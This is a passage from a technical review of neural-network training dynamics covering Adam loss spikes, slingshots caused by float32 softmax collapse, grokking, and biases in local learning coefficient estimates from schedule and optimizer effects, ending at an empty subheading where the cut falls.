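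Molybog and colleagues (2023) gave an earlier account of spikes in large-scale training. As Bai and colleagues summarize it, gradients and v in the shallow layers could shrink almost to zero and then jump when a large gradient arrived. In the quadratic example, the instability itself produces the large gradient, without any outside event. But the data can matter in practice. Chowdhery and colleagues (2023) found that they could mitigate spikes in a large model by restarting from an earlier checkpoint and skipping the batches around the spike.

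### Which settings of β₁ and β₂ produce spikes

Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, mapped the settings that lead to repeated spikes. They used six small models, which included transformers for modular arithmetic and Shakespeare text, two image classifiers and an autoencoder for handwritten digits. For each model they varied only β₁ and β₂, and found that spikes occurred when β₂ was above a boundary of the form

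1 − β₂ = C (1 − β₁)^p

The exponent p was between 0.75 and 1.05 in all six models, so the boundary was close to proportional. But p was about 3 on the loss ½x².

This difference strongly affects which settings avoid spikes. At β₁ = 0.9, the fitted boundary is β₂ ≈ 0.987 for the quadratic and β₂ ≈ 0.73 for modular division. A β₂ of 0.95, which is common in language model training, would prevent spikes on the quadratic but not in the modular-division network. Lowering β₂ from 0.999 may make spikes rarer without eliminating them.

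Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the loss when a network is very confident. Close to the minimum the loss is nearly flat and quadratic, but this core is narrow and has steep walls. In one modular-division run, the walls began at a displacement of roughly 10⁻⁶, while a typical update was about 6 × 10⁻⁶. Along the walls the loss grew roughly as the eleventh power of distance, so doubling the distance multiplied the loss by about 2,000. The Hessian describes only the core, so it can badly underestimate how much the loss rises when a step goes beyond it.

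To test this idea, they ran Adam on losses of the form |x|ⁿ. For n above 2, the boundary became nearly proportional, with a slope of about 12(n − 2)/(3n − 4). With the wall exponent from modular division, this formula gives 1 − β₂ = 0.37 at β₁ = 0.9, whereas the network's fitted boundary gives 0.27, which is reasonable agreement for such a simple model. They found the slope formula by fitting and have not derived it. They also used a single random seed for all six networks.

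### The slingshot effect

Some spikes occur long after the network classifies every training example correctly. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022) describes a cycle in which the weights of the last layer first grow rapidly while the training loss stays low. The loss then spikes, and the network misclassifies some training examples. Finally, the size of the last-layer weights levels off until the next cycle.

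Their main example was a two-layer transformer that learned division modulo a prime. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, no weight decay and a warmup of only 10 steps. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but accuracy on new examples didn't start to improve until after step 100,000. Without explicit regularization, this delayed improvement, known as grokking, happened almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots.

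Thilak and colleagues also saw slingshots in image classifiers and deep linear models, and with AdamW and RMSProp. They saw none with SGD, with or without momentum, or with Adagrad, whose sum of squared gradients never shrinks.

They suspected that the last-layer weights grew until the loss became too sharply curved for Adam, which then threw the parameters into another region. A simplified version of Adam without memory is guaranteed to converge on a quadratic if the curvature is below 2ε/η, where η is the learning rate. At their learning rate, this limit is 0.00002 for ε = 10⁻⁸ and 0.02 for ε = 10⁻⁵. Raising ε should therefore prevent slingshots, and at 10⁻⁵ it did, but the model in that run had not generalized after 500,000 steps.

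The curvature along the update peaked whenever the weight growth levelled off, which fits their explanation. But the instability could itself cause curvature to peak during a spike, and raising ε limits Adam's step size whatever triggers the spike. Neither result therefore establishes that curvature causes the spikes.

### How rounding can cause a slingshot

Limited numerical precision may also explain slingshots. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, credit Nanda and colleagues with first noticing that lower precision made slingshots worse. Prieto and colleagues (2025) then found that when a network is confident enough, the gradient for the correct class rounds to exactly zero. They called this softmax collapse and found that it stopped test accuracy from improving. According to Liu and colleagues, Prieto and colleagues thought slingshots might let training avoid the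 collapse. Liu and colleagues instead argue that the collapse causes slingshots.

#### The missing gradient

Logits are the class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the targets each add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero.

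Most of these experiments used float32, which has 24 significant bits. The next float32 number after 1 is about 1 + 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so adding something much smaller to 1 leaves it unchanged. The software computes the softmax denominator by adding 1 for the largest logit and e^(−gap) for each of the others, where the gap is the distance below the largest. Once the gap exceeds 23 ln 2, or about 16, the smaller terms can disappear from this sum. The correct class then has a probability of exactly 1 and a gradient of exactly 0.

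The wrong classes still have small positive gradients, because float32 can represent tiny numbers on their own. For example, with three classes and a gap of 18, the gradients are:

| Class | Logit | Exact gradient | Gradient in float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18 | −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Wrong | 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sum | | 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

#### The feedback loop

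The last layer has one row of weights per class. Each class's logit is the dot product of its row and the features, which are the outputs of the previous layer. The gradient for a row is the loss gradient with respect to its logit, times the features. In exact arithmetic, these row gradients sum to zero, so gradient descent would never change the average row, but float32 rounding makes it move.

Let K be the number of classes and ρ the total probability on the wrong classes. Under collapse, when the classes are balanced, one gradient step changes the averages by

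change in mean weights = −(ηρ/K) × mean features

change in mean features = −ηρ × mean weights

The mean weights move in the opposite direction to the mean features. This pushes the features further from the mean weights, which pushes the weights further still. Both grow by a factor of 1 + ηρ/√K per step, so the growth is exponential while ρ stays roughly constant.

With an ordinary learning rate of η = 0.001, ρ = 10⁻⁸ and ten classes, the averages would need about 3 × 10¹¹ steps to grow by a factor of e, which is far too slow to matter. But when gradients are tiny, Adam can multiply them by up to η/ε, or 100,000. At that effective rate, the same growth takes about 3,200 steps. This estimate is rough because the theory assumes plain gradient descent and treats the features as if training could move them freely.

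Adding the same vector to every row shifts all the logits equally, so it doesn't change the probabilities directly. It does change them indirectly, because examples with more probability on the wrong classes move faster in the shared direction, which spreads out the features within each class. Eventually some example's logit gap drops back below 16, and its correct-class gradient suddenly reappears.

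#### The jump in update size

Adam is badly prepared for this gradient, because v has become tiny. In the experiment, updates in the last layer were typically around 0.00001 before a spike and clustered near plus or minus 0.0004 when it occurred. Liu and colleagues explain the larger value with a single parameter, using η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Its gradient is 3 × 10⁻⁹ before the spike and then jumps to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, so

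m = 0.9 × 3 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ = 1.46 × 10⁻⁸

√v = √(0.95 × 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ + 0.05 × 1.42 × 10⁻¹⁴) = 2.7 × 10⁻⁸

update = 0.001 × 1.46 × 10⁻⁸/(2.7 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸) = 0.0004

Their printed formula has ε inside the square root, which would give an update of only 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The value they report requires ε outside the root, as in standard Adam.

The example reproduces the size of the update at the spike but not the jump. A steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ already produces updates of 0.00023, more than twenty times as large as those they observed. A smaller starting gradient fits much better:

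| | Update before the spike | Update at the spike |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ before the spike | 0.00023 | 0.00040 |
| Gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ before the spike | 0.00001 | 0.00033 |
| Observed | 0.00001 | 0.0004 |

The measured 3 × 10⁻⁹ is an average over examples, and many individual parameters may have had smaller gradients. The correction doesn't affect the main argument, because many parameters still move by nearly the same large amount at once, which is enough to make the predictions almost random.

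### Testing the rounding explanation

Liu and colleagues changed one part of training at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Compute the loss in float64 | No slingshots |
| Make the logit gradients sum to zero by subtracting their mean | No slingshots |
| Add batch normalization just before the last layer | No slingshots |
| Raise ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | Fewer slingshots |
| Raise ε to 10⁻⁵ | No slingshots |
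| Switch to gradient descent with a rate of 100,000 once the loss is zero | A spike at about the same epoch, with no recovery |
| Use label smoothing | No slingshots, but spikes at the stability limit |

The first result is the strongest evidence for rounding, because the slingshots disappeared while the parameters stayed in float32 and Adam was unchanged. Float64 has 53 significant bits, so the same collapse would occur only if the gap exceeded about 36. Another control rules out underflow, the rounding of extremely small numbers to zero. Keeping every logit within 100 of the largest prevented underflow, but the spikes continued.

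The zero-sum projection stops the drift in the mean weights, but it also restores a gradient for the correct class. In the three-class example, subtracting the mean changes the gradients from 0, 1.5 and 1.5 (in units of 10⁻⁸) to −1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, exactly a third of the true gradients. Batch normalization isolates the feedback loop better because it breaks the loop by removing the mean features, while the loss stays at exactly zero and the collapse continues. Slingshots do not occur in that case, which is good evidence that the feedback loop matters.

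The switch to gradient descent shows that the onset requires very large steps but not an adaptive optimizer. At a learning rate of 100,000, a gradient of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ moves a parameter by 0.012, about thirty times as far as Adam's update. Adam can recover because the large gradients raise v, which shortens its next steps, but gradient descent has no such mechanism.

#### Two kinds of spike

Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class, for example from 100% to 90%, and divides the rest among the other classes. With ten classes, a perfect prediction then has a logit gap of only 4.4, so rounding can't remove the correct-class gradient. But as the predictions approach their targets, the gradients still vanish while the curvature no longer does. The small gradients let v shrink, and because the curvature remains, Adam can reach its stability limit. This is the mechanism in Bai and colleagues'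 quadratic example.

With ordinary targets, Liu and colleagues prove that the curvature goes to zero as the predictions become certain, and they conclude that slingshots don't come from the stability limit. The proof alone doesn't justify this, because Adam's limit applies to the preconditioned curvature, and √v shrinks too. A more convincing test used a network with 20 hidden units. In float32 it had spikes early and late in training. In float64 only the early ones remained, so the two kinds can occur in the same run.

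Rounding can't explain every Adam spike. Tang and colleagues computed the loss in float64 for their Shakespeare model, and it still spiked repeatedly. In their modular-division run, the average logit gap just before one spike, weighted by each term's contribution to the loss, was about 17. That is close to the float32 threshold, so rounding may have contributed to that spike.

#### When slingshots don't occur

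On CIFAR-10, slingshots occurred in all 20 runs across four architectures, with five random seeds each: a fully connected network, a vision transformer, and a convolutional network with and without batch normalization inside its convolutional layers. A ResNet18 had no slingshots. Its wrong-class probability ρ kept falling quickly, whereas ρ nearly levelled off in the other networks. If ρ falls in proportion to 1/t, the growth from the feedback loop follows a power of t instead of being exponential, and may be too slow to cause a spike.

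Most of these runs used full-batch gradients and none used weight decay, unlike ordinary training. Weight decay usually keeps the logit gaps too small for collapse. Minibatch noise makes all examples unlikely to collapse together, and gradients from those that haven't collapsed keep v from becoming too small. In a convolutional network with batches of 256, about half the examples had collapsed after a million steps, but no slingshot followed. The mean features and logits still grew abnormally, so the rounding error can affect training without producing a visible spike.

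Language models behaved differently. In a 110-million-parameter model, about 4,000 of the 131,000 tokens in each batch had exactly zero loss, many of them in predictable phrases such as "example.org". After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 183 with a float32 loss and 498 with a float64 loss, the opposite of what should happen if rounding were driving the growth of the logits.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to unequal word frequencies. Common tokens give the last layer a large mean even without rounding, and the features grow in the same direction as that mean. Rounding error pushes the mean and the features in opposite directions, so it may partly hold back the growth. This explanation is plausible but less well tested than the one for slingshots. It also means a result about precision in image classifiers may not hold for language models.

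### When a rounding error leads to grokking

In modular division, each slingshot coincided with a stepwise rise in test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps. The improvement remained after the training loss recovered from each spike, so the network had learned something new, even though a rounding error set off the change.

Consistent with this, Thilak and colleagues found that the features hardly changed while the last-layer weights were growing, then changed rapidly at the transition. Liu and colleagues suggest that each spike moves the network out of its current solution and lets training resume in a different region, which may be flatter and generalize better. If so, the training after the spike determines what the network learns.

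Grokking can occur without slingshots, for example with weight decay or a squared-error loss, and not every slingshot leads to grokking. For modular division without regularization, the evidence linking the two is mainly their timing and the runs in which a large ε prevented both. But ε also changes Adam's ordinary steps, so a large ε could have slowed the learning of the general solution in some way other than by preventing slingshots.

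These transitions fit the mixed verdict. Removing the spikes as numerical noise would discard the moments when the network improves. The posterior is the same in float32 and float64, and it might still put more mass on the general solution than on the memorizing one. But Liu and colleagues did not estimate the local learning coefficient before and after a spike, so their results can't show whether posterior mass shifts between the two solutions.

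## How schedule and optimizer state affect estimates of the local learning coefficient

At most stage boundaries, the case for a Bayesian phase transition rests on a rise in the estimated LLC. That estimate depends on how far the checkpoint's loss is above the minimum and how sharply the loss curves around it. The learning-rate schedule and the optimizer affect both, so the estimate can rise during learning-rate decay while the true LLC stays the same.

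### How the estimator works

Lau and colleagues use in reverse the earlier result that posterior samples near a minimum have an average excess loss of λ/(nβ). They draw samples near a checkpoint w*, measure how far the loss rises on average, and multiply by nβ:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

If nβ is 1,000 and the samples have an average loss 0.05 higher than the checkpoint's, the estimate is 50.

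The samples have to stay near the checkpoint, so the sampler pulls them towards it with strength γ. The target distribution is

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²)

and each step of the sampler is a gradient step with added noise:

w ← w − (ε/2)[nβ × minibatch gradient + γ(w − w*)] + Gaussian noise with variance ε

This method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, and ε is its step size, not Adam's constant. The default β is 1/log n, which makes nβ about 4,600 for 50,000 examples. Lau and colleagues conjecture that sampling with the pull gives the same coefficient as sampling inside a small ball around the minimum, under conditions on γ that they leave to future work.

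They tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices and have a known formula for the LLC. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters, even when SGD had found the minimum. But the training labels contained almost no noise, so the minibatch gradients nearly vanish once the network fits its data, and SGD stops fluctuating. The test therefore doesn't cover checkpoints where SGD is still fluctuating above the minimum loss.

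The definition requires w* to be a local minimum. Researchers nevertheless apply the estimator throughout training, when the checkpoint usually isn't at one.

### Checkpoints above the minimum

The size of the resulting bias is easy to calculate for a quadratic loss. (The calculations from here on are original unless they name a source.) Suppose the loss has 100 curved directions, so the true LLC is 50, and jitter has left the checkpoint Δ above the minimum. If the pull is weak, the samples spread around the minimum, not around the checkpoint, and their average loss is 50/(nβ) above the minimum. Measured from the checkpoint, the rise is only 50/(nβ) − Δ. Multiplying by nβ gives

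estimated LLC = 50 − nβΔ

With nβ = 1,000, a decay that lowers Δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the estimate from 40 to 49, even though the true LLC stays at 50.

The same result has a simple form in terms of temperature. If SGD's noise is isotropic,

estimated LLC = true LLC × (1 − SGD's temperature / sampler's temperature)

In the example, the sampler's temperature is 0.001, and SGD's is 0.0002 before the decay and 0.00002 after it. If SGD's temperature is higher than the sampler's, the estimate is negative.

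This bias looks like a Bayesian phase transition because the loss falls by 0.009 while the estimate rises by 9, which resembles the required trade-off between loss and LLC. The ratio of the rise to the fall is nβ, whatever the size of the fall. With the default β, nβ equals n/log n, so the crossing formula from Chen and colleagues gives a critical sample size of exactly n, the size of the dataset used for the estimate. A calculated critical size very close to n is therefore a reason to suspect jitter.

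Adam can cause the same change at a constant learning rate. A burst of large gradients like the one in the earlier example halves Adam's temperature, so Δ falls from 0.01 to 0.005. The estimate rises to 45, then returns to 40 as v shrinks.

Sampling at two temperatures can reveal the bias, because the bias is proportional to nβ while the true LLC stays fixed. At nβ = 500, the estimate would be 45 before the decay and 49.5 after it. In both cases, a straight line through the estimates for 500 and 1,000 reaches 50 at nβ = 0. This extrapolation works only if the pull is still weak at the lower value of nβ.

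#### Stronger pull

A strong pull keeps the samples from sliding down to the minimum, so one might expect it to remove the bias. For a direction with curvature h, let

u = nβh/(nβh + γ)

which is close to 1 when the pull is weak and close to 0 when it is strong. The direction then contributes

u/2 − nβΔ × u(2 − u)

where Δ is now that direction's share of the excess loss. A stronger pull does reduce the bias, but it reduces the rest of the estimate even more. The table uses the same example, with a curvature of 1 in every direction.

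| Pull γ | Estimate at the minimum | Before decay | After decay | Rise during decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 50 | 40 | 49 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 17.5 | 24.3 | 39% |
| 9,000 | 5 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 55% |

With the strongest pull, the estimate rises by less than 2, but that is more than half its value before the decay. On a plot scaled to fit the curve, the rise would look larger than it does with a weak pull.

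#### Hotter sampling

Lowering nβ is better protection. Hoogland and colleagues replaced the default n/log n with m/log m, where m is the number of examples in a minibatch. For their language model m was 100, so nβ was 21.7. On a quadratic loss, a 0.07 drop in loss from reduced jitter could then raise the estimate by at most 1.5. With the default setting and a million examples, the same drop could raise it by about 5,000. They lowered nβ for a different reason, which was that a large value forces the sampler to take very small steps and so requires long chains.

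The disadvantage of hot sampling is that it measures degeneracy on a coarser scale. The loss w⁴ + 0.01w² has an LLC of 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates very close to the minimum. At nβ = 21.7, the samples spread far enough for the quartic term to dominate, and the estimate is about 0.26.

#### Sloping ground

A checkpoint may also be on a long slope with no minimum nearby, as on the floor of a river valley. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates the estimate for an exactly linear loss with gradient g. In the notation used here, it is

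−(nβ)² |g|²/γ

With nβ = 1,000, γ = 100 and a gradient of length 0.1, this is −100. There is no minimum or curvature, so the estimate depends only on the gradient and the sampler's settings. It rises towards zero as training reaches regions with smaller gradients.

### Dependence on curvature

Even at an exact minimum, the estimate depends on curvature, which the true LLC does not. Every quadratic direction should contribute 1/2. With the pull, it contributes u/2, or

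nβh/(2(nβh + γ))

so a direction whose curvature is γ/(nβ) contributes only half of what it should. Flatter directions contribute less still.

Short chains have a similar effect. The sampler starts at the checkpoint and takes about 2/(ε(nβh + γ)) steps to spread out in a direction with curvature h. When nβh + γ is small, a chain may end before then, with the samples having hardly moved in that direction and the loss having hardly risen. Lau and colleagues warn that too few steps, or steps that are too small, lead to underestimates. They recommend running the chain past the point where the sampled loss stops rising and discarding the samples before it.

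Long steps cause the opposite error. The sampler overshoots in sharp directions, much as gradient descent does, and becomes unstable when nβh + γ exceeds 4/ε. Even below that limit, it spreads too widely in these directions and overestimates their contribution to the local learning coefficient.

The next table applies these formulas to three published sets of sampler settings, ignoring the sampler's minibatch noise. For the 18-layer image network, Lau and colleagues used a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and a pull of 1, and kept the last 300 of 3,000 steps. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues used a step size of 0.001, a pull of 100 and chains of 200 steps. For a transformer that solves linear regression problems from examples in its input, Hoogland and colleagues used a step size of 0.0003 and multiplied both the gradient and the displacement from the checkpoint by 0.01 at each sampling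 step. They ran these chains for 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000.

| Curvature | Image network | Language model | Regression transformer | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.088 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

In the image network, flat directions count for too little because the chains are short, and longer chains would correct this. In the two transformers the pull is responsible, so longer chains would make almost no difference. The overcounting in the bottom row comes from the step size. (Hoogland and colleagues give the language model's pull as 100 in their text and 200 in a table. The higher value would roughly halve its contributions at curvatures of 1 and below.)

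With the language model's settings, an estimate is close to a weighted sum of curvatures when most directions have a curvature well below 5. The schedule can change this sum because a lower learning rate raises the limit on sharpness, which lets curvature grow during decay. If one direction's curvature rises from 10 to 100, its contribution rises from 0.37 to 1.10. Usually only a few directions are near the limit, though, so a large change in the estimate would require curvature to change in many other directions too.

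Lau and colleagues chose one set of sampler settings for each group of image-network runs. A few chains diverged or gave negative estimates, and they removed these by hand. Hoogland and colleagues warn that settings that work at the end of training can make chains diverge at earlier checkpoints.

#### Learning rates and estimated LLCs in image networks

These biases complicate Lau and colleagues' finding that higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum all lowered the estimated LLC. All three changes raise SGD's temperature, so the bias from jitter would lower the estimate in each case, even if the LLC stayed the same.

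That bias was probably small by the end of most runs, but it could have been much larger early in training. Cross-entropy loss can't be negative, so the gap between a checkpoint's training loss and the minimum is at most the training loss itself. With a training loss of 0.001 and nβ of 4,600, the bias is at most 4.6.

Curvature is harder to rule out as an explanation for the lower estimates. The learning rates ranged from 0.005 to 0.2, which put the limits on sharpness between 400 and 10. Directions that sharp contribute about 1/2 in either case, so the limit alone can't explain the lower estimates. But every run had 30,000 steps, so the total learning rate summed over steps was 40 times as large in the run with the highest rate as in the run with the lowest. Cross-entropy loss gets flatter as a network becomes more confident, which would lower the contribution of directions with a curvature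 below about 1.

This explanation doesn't cover the batch-size comparison, in which every run had the same learning rate and number of steps. But smaller batches are noisier, and noise can move parameters towards flatter parts of a valley floor. Test accuracy also improved as the estimates fell, so the networks probably learned different solutions. It is uncertain how much of the fall in the estimates reflects a lower LLC.

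Lau and colleagues say they can't calibrate estimates for this network because its true LLC is unknown, and they recommend comparing values with everything else held constant. Two checkpoints on either side of a learning-rate decay don't meet that condition. In the image-network experiments, the learning rate varied between runs and no decay was described within a run, so the results don't show how an estimate changes when the rate falls during training.

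### Optimizer state and preconditioned samplers

One way optimizer state can affect an estimate is by changing where the parameters are at the saved checkpoint. Adam's running averages, m and v, influence how far above the minimum the parameters are and how sharp the surrounding region is. This effect remains even if the researcher discards m and v, because the estimator starts from the saved parameters.

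The sampler may also have its own preconditioner. If this multiplies the gradient and the pull toward the starting weights by a for one parameter, it should also multiply the variance of that parameter's added noise by a. The sampler then has the same target distribution but reaches it at a different speed. With long enough chains and small enough steps, the choice of a fixed preconditioner would not affect the estimate.

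Preconditioning can change the estimate a great deal when chains are short. In the image network, a direction with a curvature of 0.1 contributes 0.12 to the estimate, or 0.33 if the preconditioner multiplies its steps by 4. If a researcher initializes the sampler's preconditioner with 1/√v from Adam, two checkpoints with identical parameters could have different estimated LLCs because a burst of large gradients had raised v in one of them. Starting the preconditioner from the same value at every checkpoint avoids this problem, provided it doesn't adapt during sampling. An adaptive preconditioner can also change the target distribution unless the sampler includes a correction.

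#### Why samplers use preconditioners

Preconditioning is meant to correct for differences in scale between parameters. In a ReLU network, dividing one layer's weights and biases by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. The LLC also stays the same, as Lau and colleagues prove for any smooth, invertible change of variables. But the curvature becomes 100 times as large in the first layer and a hundredth as large in the second.

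If one direction in each layer has a curvature of 1, the two together contribute 0.18 to the estimate with the language model's sampler settings. After the rescaling, their curvatures are 100 and 0.01 and they contribute 1.10, although the network computes the same function.

Lau and colleagues tested this symmetry on small networks, using a fixed preconditioner set by hand to match the rescaling. The estimate stayed constant as the scale factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. Their printed formula rescales the gradient but not the noise. On a quadratic loss with a weak pull toward the starting point, each direction would then contribute 1/(2a) to the estimate, where a is the preconditioner's value in that direction, so the estimate would change with the preconditioner. Since it stayed constant, their code presumably rescaled the noise as well.

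They knew the right preconditioner because they had created the rescaling themselves, but in a trained network the sampler has to estimate one. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compared five samplers on deep linear networks with known LLCs, some with around 100 million parameters. Its method can generate parameters with different degeneracy in the same network, so a sampler has to rank these correctly and not just distinguish large networks from small ones. The most accurate sampler used an RMSProp preconditioner, which rescales steps the same way Adam's does.

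This is a good reason to use preconditioning, but the benchmark runs every test at a known minimum. It measures how accurately a sampler explores the region around that minimum and provides no evidence about checkpoints whose loss is above a minimum.

Theory offers little help here because, as Hitchcock and Hoogland point out, most convergence proofs for these samplers require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when N is above 1. In such cases the basic sampler can diverge if it explores the whole parameter space. It works well locally, but this is an empirical finding that has not been fully explained.

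### An estimator that needs no reference loss

Jitter biases the estimate because the estimator subtracts the checkpoint's loss. Cai avoids this with a method from Imai (2019) that uses the variance of the sampled losses. In a low-temperature posterior around a minimum, this variance is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying it by (nβ)² gives λ. Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the estimate.

In the quadratic example with a weak pull, this estimate is 50 both before and after the decay. With a pull of 1,000, it falls from 15 to 12.8, while the standard estimate rises from 17.5 to 24.3. If the two estimates move in opposite directions as the loss falls, reduced jitter is a likely cause.

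Researchers usually measure each sampled loss on a minibatch. The minibatch noise averages out when they estimate the mean loss, but it inflates the variance, and multiplying by (nβ)² makes that error very large. Cai measures the loss at the same parameters on several independent minibatches, estimates the noise from how much the results differ, and subtracts it. On the loss w² with artificial noise, where the true LLC is 0.5, the correction reduced the estimate from 6.8 to 0.58. The sampler's finite step size accounts for much of the remaining error.

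Cai then trained five networks on handwritten digits and estimated the LLC at many checkpoints. The table shows the estimates at nβ = 10,000, averaged over the five networks. The first three estimates use the same samples and differ only in the loss that Cai subtracted.

| Epoch | Subtract the checkpoint's loss | Subtract the lowest sampled loss | Subtract the lowest loss sampled at epoch 100 | Corrected variance |
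|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 503 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 91 | 228 |

Between epochs 40 and 100, the standard estimate rises by almost half, while the values in the next two columns fall. The choice of reference loss therefore determines whether the network appears to become more or less degenerate. At epoch 1, the large negative estimate and large positive variance are expected on a steep slope, where the linear formula gives them opposite signs.

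Correcting for noise also matters in practice. Minibatch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. The uncorrected variance fell from 801 to 559 between epochs 40 and 100, hiding the rise shown in the last column.

Cai is appropriately cautious about interpreting that rise as a change in the LLC. The rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and pull strength, so it is unlikely to be random error. But when Cai removed the part of the loss that varied linearly with the parameters, the rise remained in only two of the five networks at the main setting. The slope at the checkpoint still affects the result, and the method doesn't correct for a sampler that has explored too little.

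### Evidence that the estimates are useful

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints are usually not at minima. They report that their LLC estimates were nevertheless stable throughout training when the sampler was pulled strongly enough toward the checkpoint, and they leave the reason as an open problem. They suggest that the sampler may be measuring the LLC of a different loss function that has a critical point at the current checkpoint.

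Their stage divisions were similar across five random seeds, with more variation late in training. This consistency is evidence against random error but not against bias, since a bias caused by the learning-rate schedule would also recur across seeds that shared the schedule. They also reused the same random noise and minibatches at every checkpoint to make the curve smoother. This is a sensible way to compare checkpoints, but it makes the curve's smoothness weak evidence of its accuracy.

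A comparison with the Hessian is stronger evidence. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the Hessian's largest eigenvalues and its trace (the sum of all its eigenvalues) in the regression transformer. These statistics showed only one of the four stage boundaries in the estimated LLC. From about step 20,000, the LLC estimate kept rising while the curvature fell, so the estimate can't simply be tracking sharpness or total curvature.

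The estimate could still depend on how curvature is distributed. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 and fifty others each have 0.1, and the first falls to 50 while the others rise to 0.5. The sharpness halves and the trace falls from 105 to 75, but with the regression transformer's sampler settings the estimate rises from 3.3 to 9.1. The true LLC is 25.5 in both cases. To rule out this explanation, a researcher would need the whole distribution of eigenvalues, including the small ones, or estimates with several values of γ.

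Independent evidence about what the network does can also support an estimate. Elliott and colleagues identified stages from their simulated mouse's behaviour, and Carroll and colleagues identified the general and specialized solutions in their transformers by comparing the networks' predictions with two known formulas. In both studies, the evidence that the solution changed doesn't depend on the estimator, although the claim that the new solution has a higher LLC does.

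## Experiments that separate schedule effects from changes in the solution

To find out what causes a stage boundary, a researcher can change one part of training and see whether the boundary moves. The table gives the predictions when everything else stays the same, including the step at which decay begins. The row for learning-rate time (the running sum of learning rates) applies to a boundary that comes after warmup and before decay.

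| What sets the boundary | Start decay 10,000 steps later | Add 2,000 warmup steps | Double the peak rate | Double the batch size | Raise precision or Adam's ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of decay | 10,000 steps later | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| End of warmup | No change | 2,000 steps later | No change | No change | No change |
| Learning-rate time | No change | 1,000 steps later | Half as many steps | No change | No change |
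| Examples seen | No change | No change | No change | Half as many steps | No change |
| Rounding or very small gradients in Adam | Hard to predict | Hard to predict | Hard to predict | Hard to predict | Shifts or disappears |

A boundary between training stages that stays at a fixed offset from the start of learning-rate decay, even when the decay starts at a different step, is caused by the schedule. A boundary that stays fixed in learning-rate time, the running sum of the learning rate over steps, is dynamical, meaning it depends on how far the optimizer has moved the parameters. A boundary that comes after the same number of examples at different learning rates and batch sizes is a better candidate for a transition driven by the data. If a boundary disappears with higher numerical precision or a larger ε in the optimizer, the optimizer caused it.

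### Changing the schedule

The simplest control is to remove the decay. In a warmup-stable-decay run, the researcher loads the checkpoint from just before the decay, keeps its optimizer state and data order, and continues at the peak rate. A cosine run needs a full rerun because, as the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* points out, the learning rate has partly decayed by the time its intermediate checkpoints are saved.

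If the boundary disappears when the learning rate is held constant, it depended on the decay. The network may still have learned something during the decay, as it did in the earlier experiment with the memorizable patch. The high rate can also hide a real change behind jitter, which averaging the weights helps reduce. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) repeats its curvature measurements at a constant rate with averaged weights, but its quadratic approximations of the loss became much less stable in that setting, so a control can affect the measurement as well as the training.

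Training conditions can also change while the learning rate is constant. In a network with normalization layers, a step of fixed length rotates a weight matrix less when the matrix's norm is larger. *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* (2026) notes that growing weights can slow this rotation during the constant-rate phase, well before the scheduled decay. Doubling the norm has much the same effect as halving the learning rate.

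The effective learning rate is the ratio of the learning rate to the size of the weight matrix. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model with four different learning-rate schedules, adjusting the weights' size at every step so that the effective learning rate followed the same path in each run. All four runs had the same initialization and data order. Three of the loss curves differed from the fourth by 0.0018 to 0.0026 on average, while changing the random seed produced differences of 0.011 for the initialization and 0.016 for the data order.

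A constant-rate control should therefore hold this ratio constant, or at least record it. The agreement isn't universal, since removing one normalization step and fixing the learned scales of the others raised the average difference to 0.018. It also concerns only the loss, and two runs with the same loss may have different internal structure. *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025) finds that loss curves follow the plain learning rate early in training and later follow the effective rate, which also depends on weight decay, so a researcher may need a different measure of training time for each part of a run.

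#### Moving the decay

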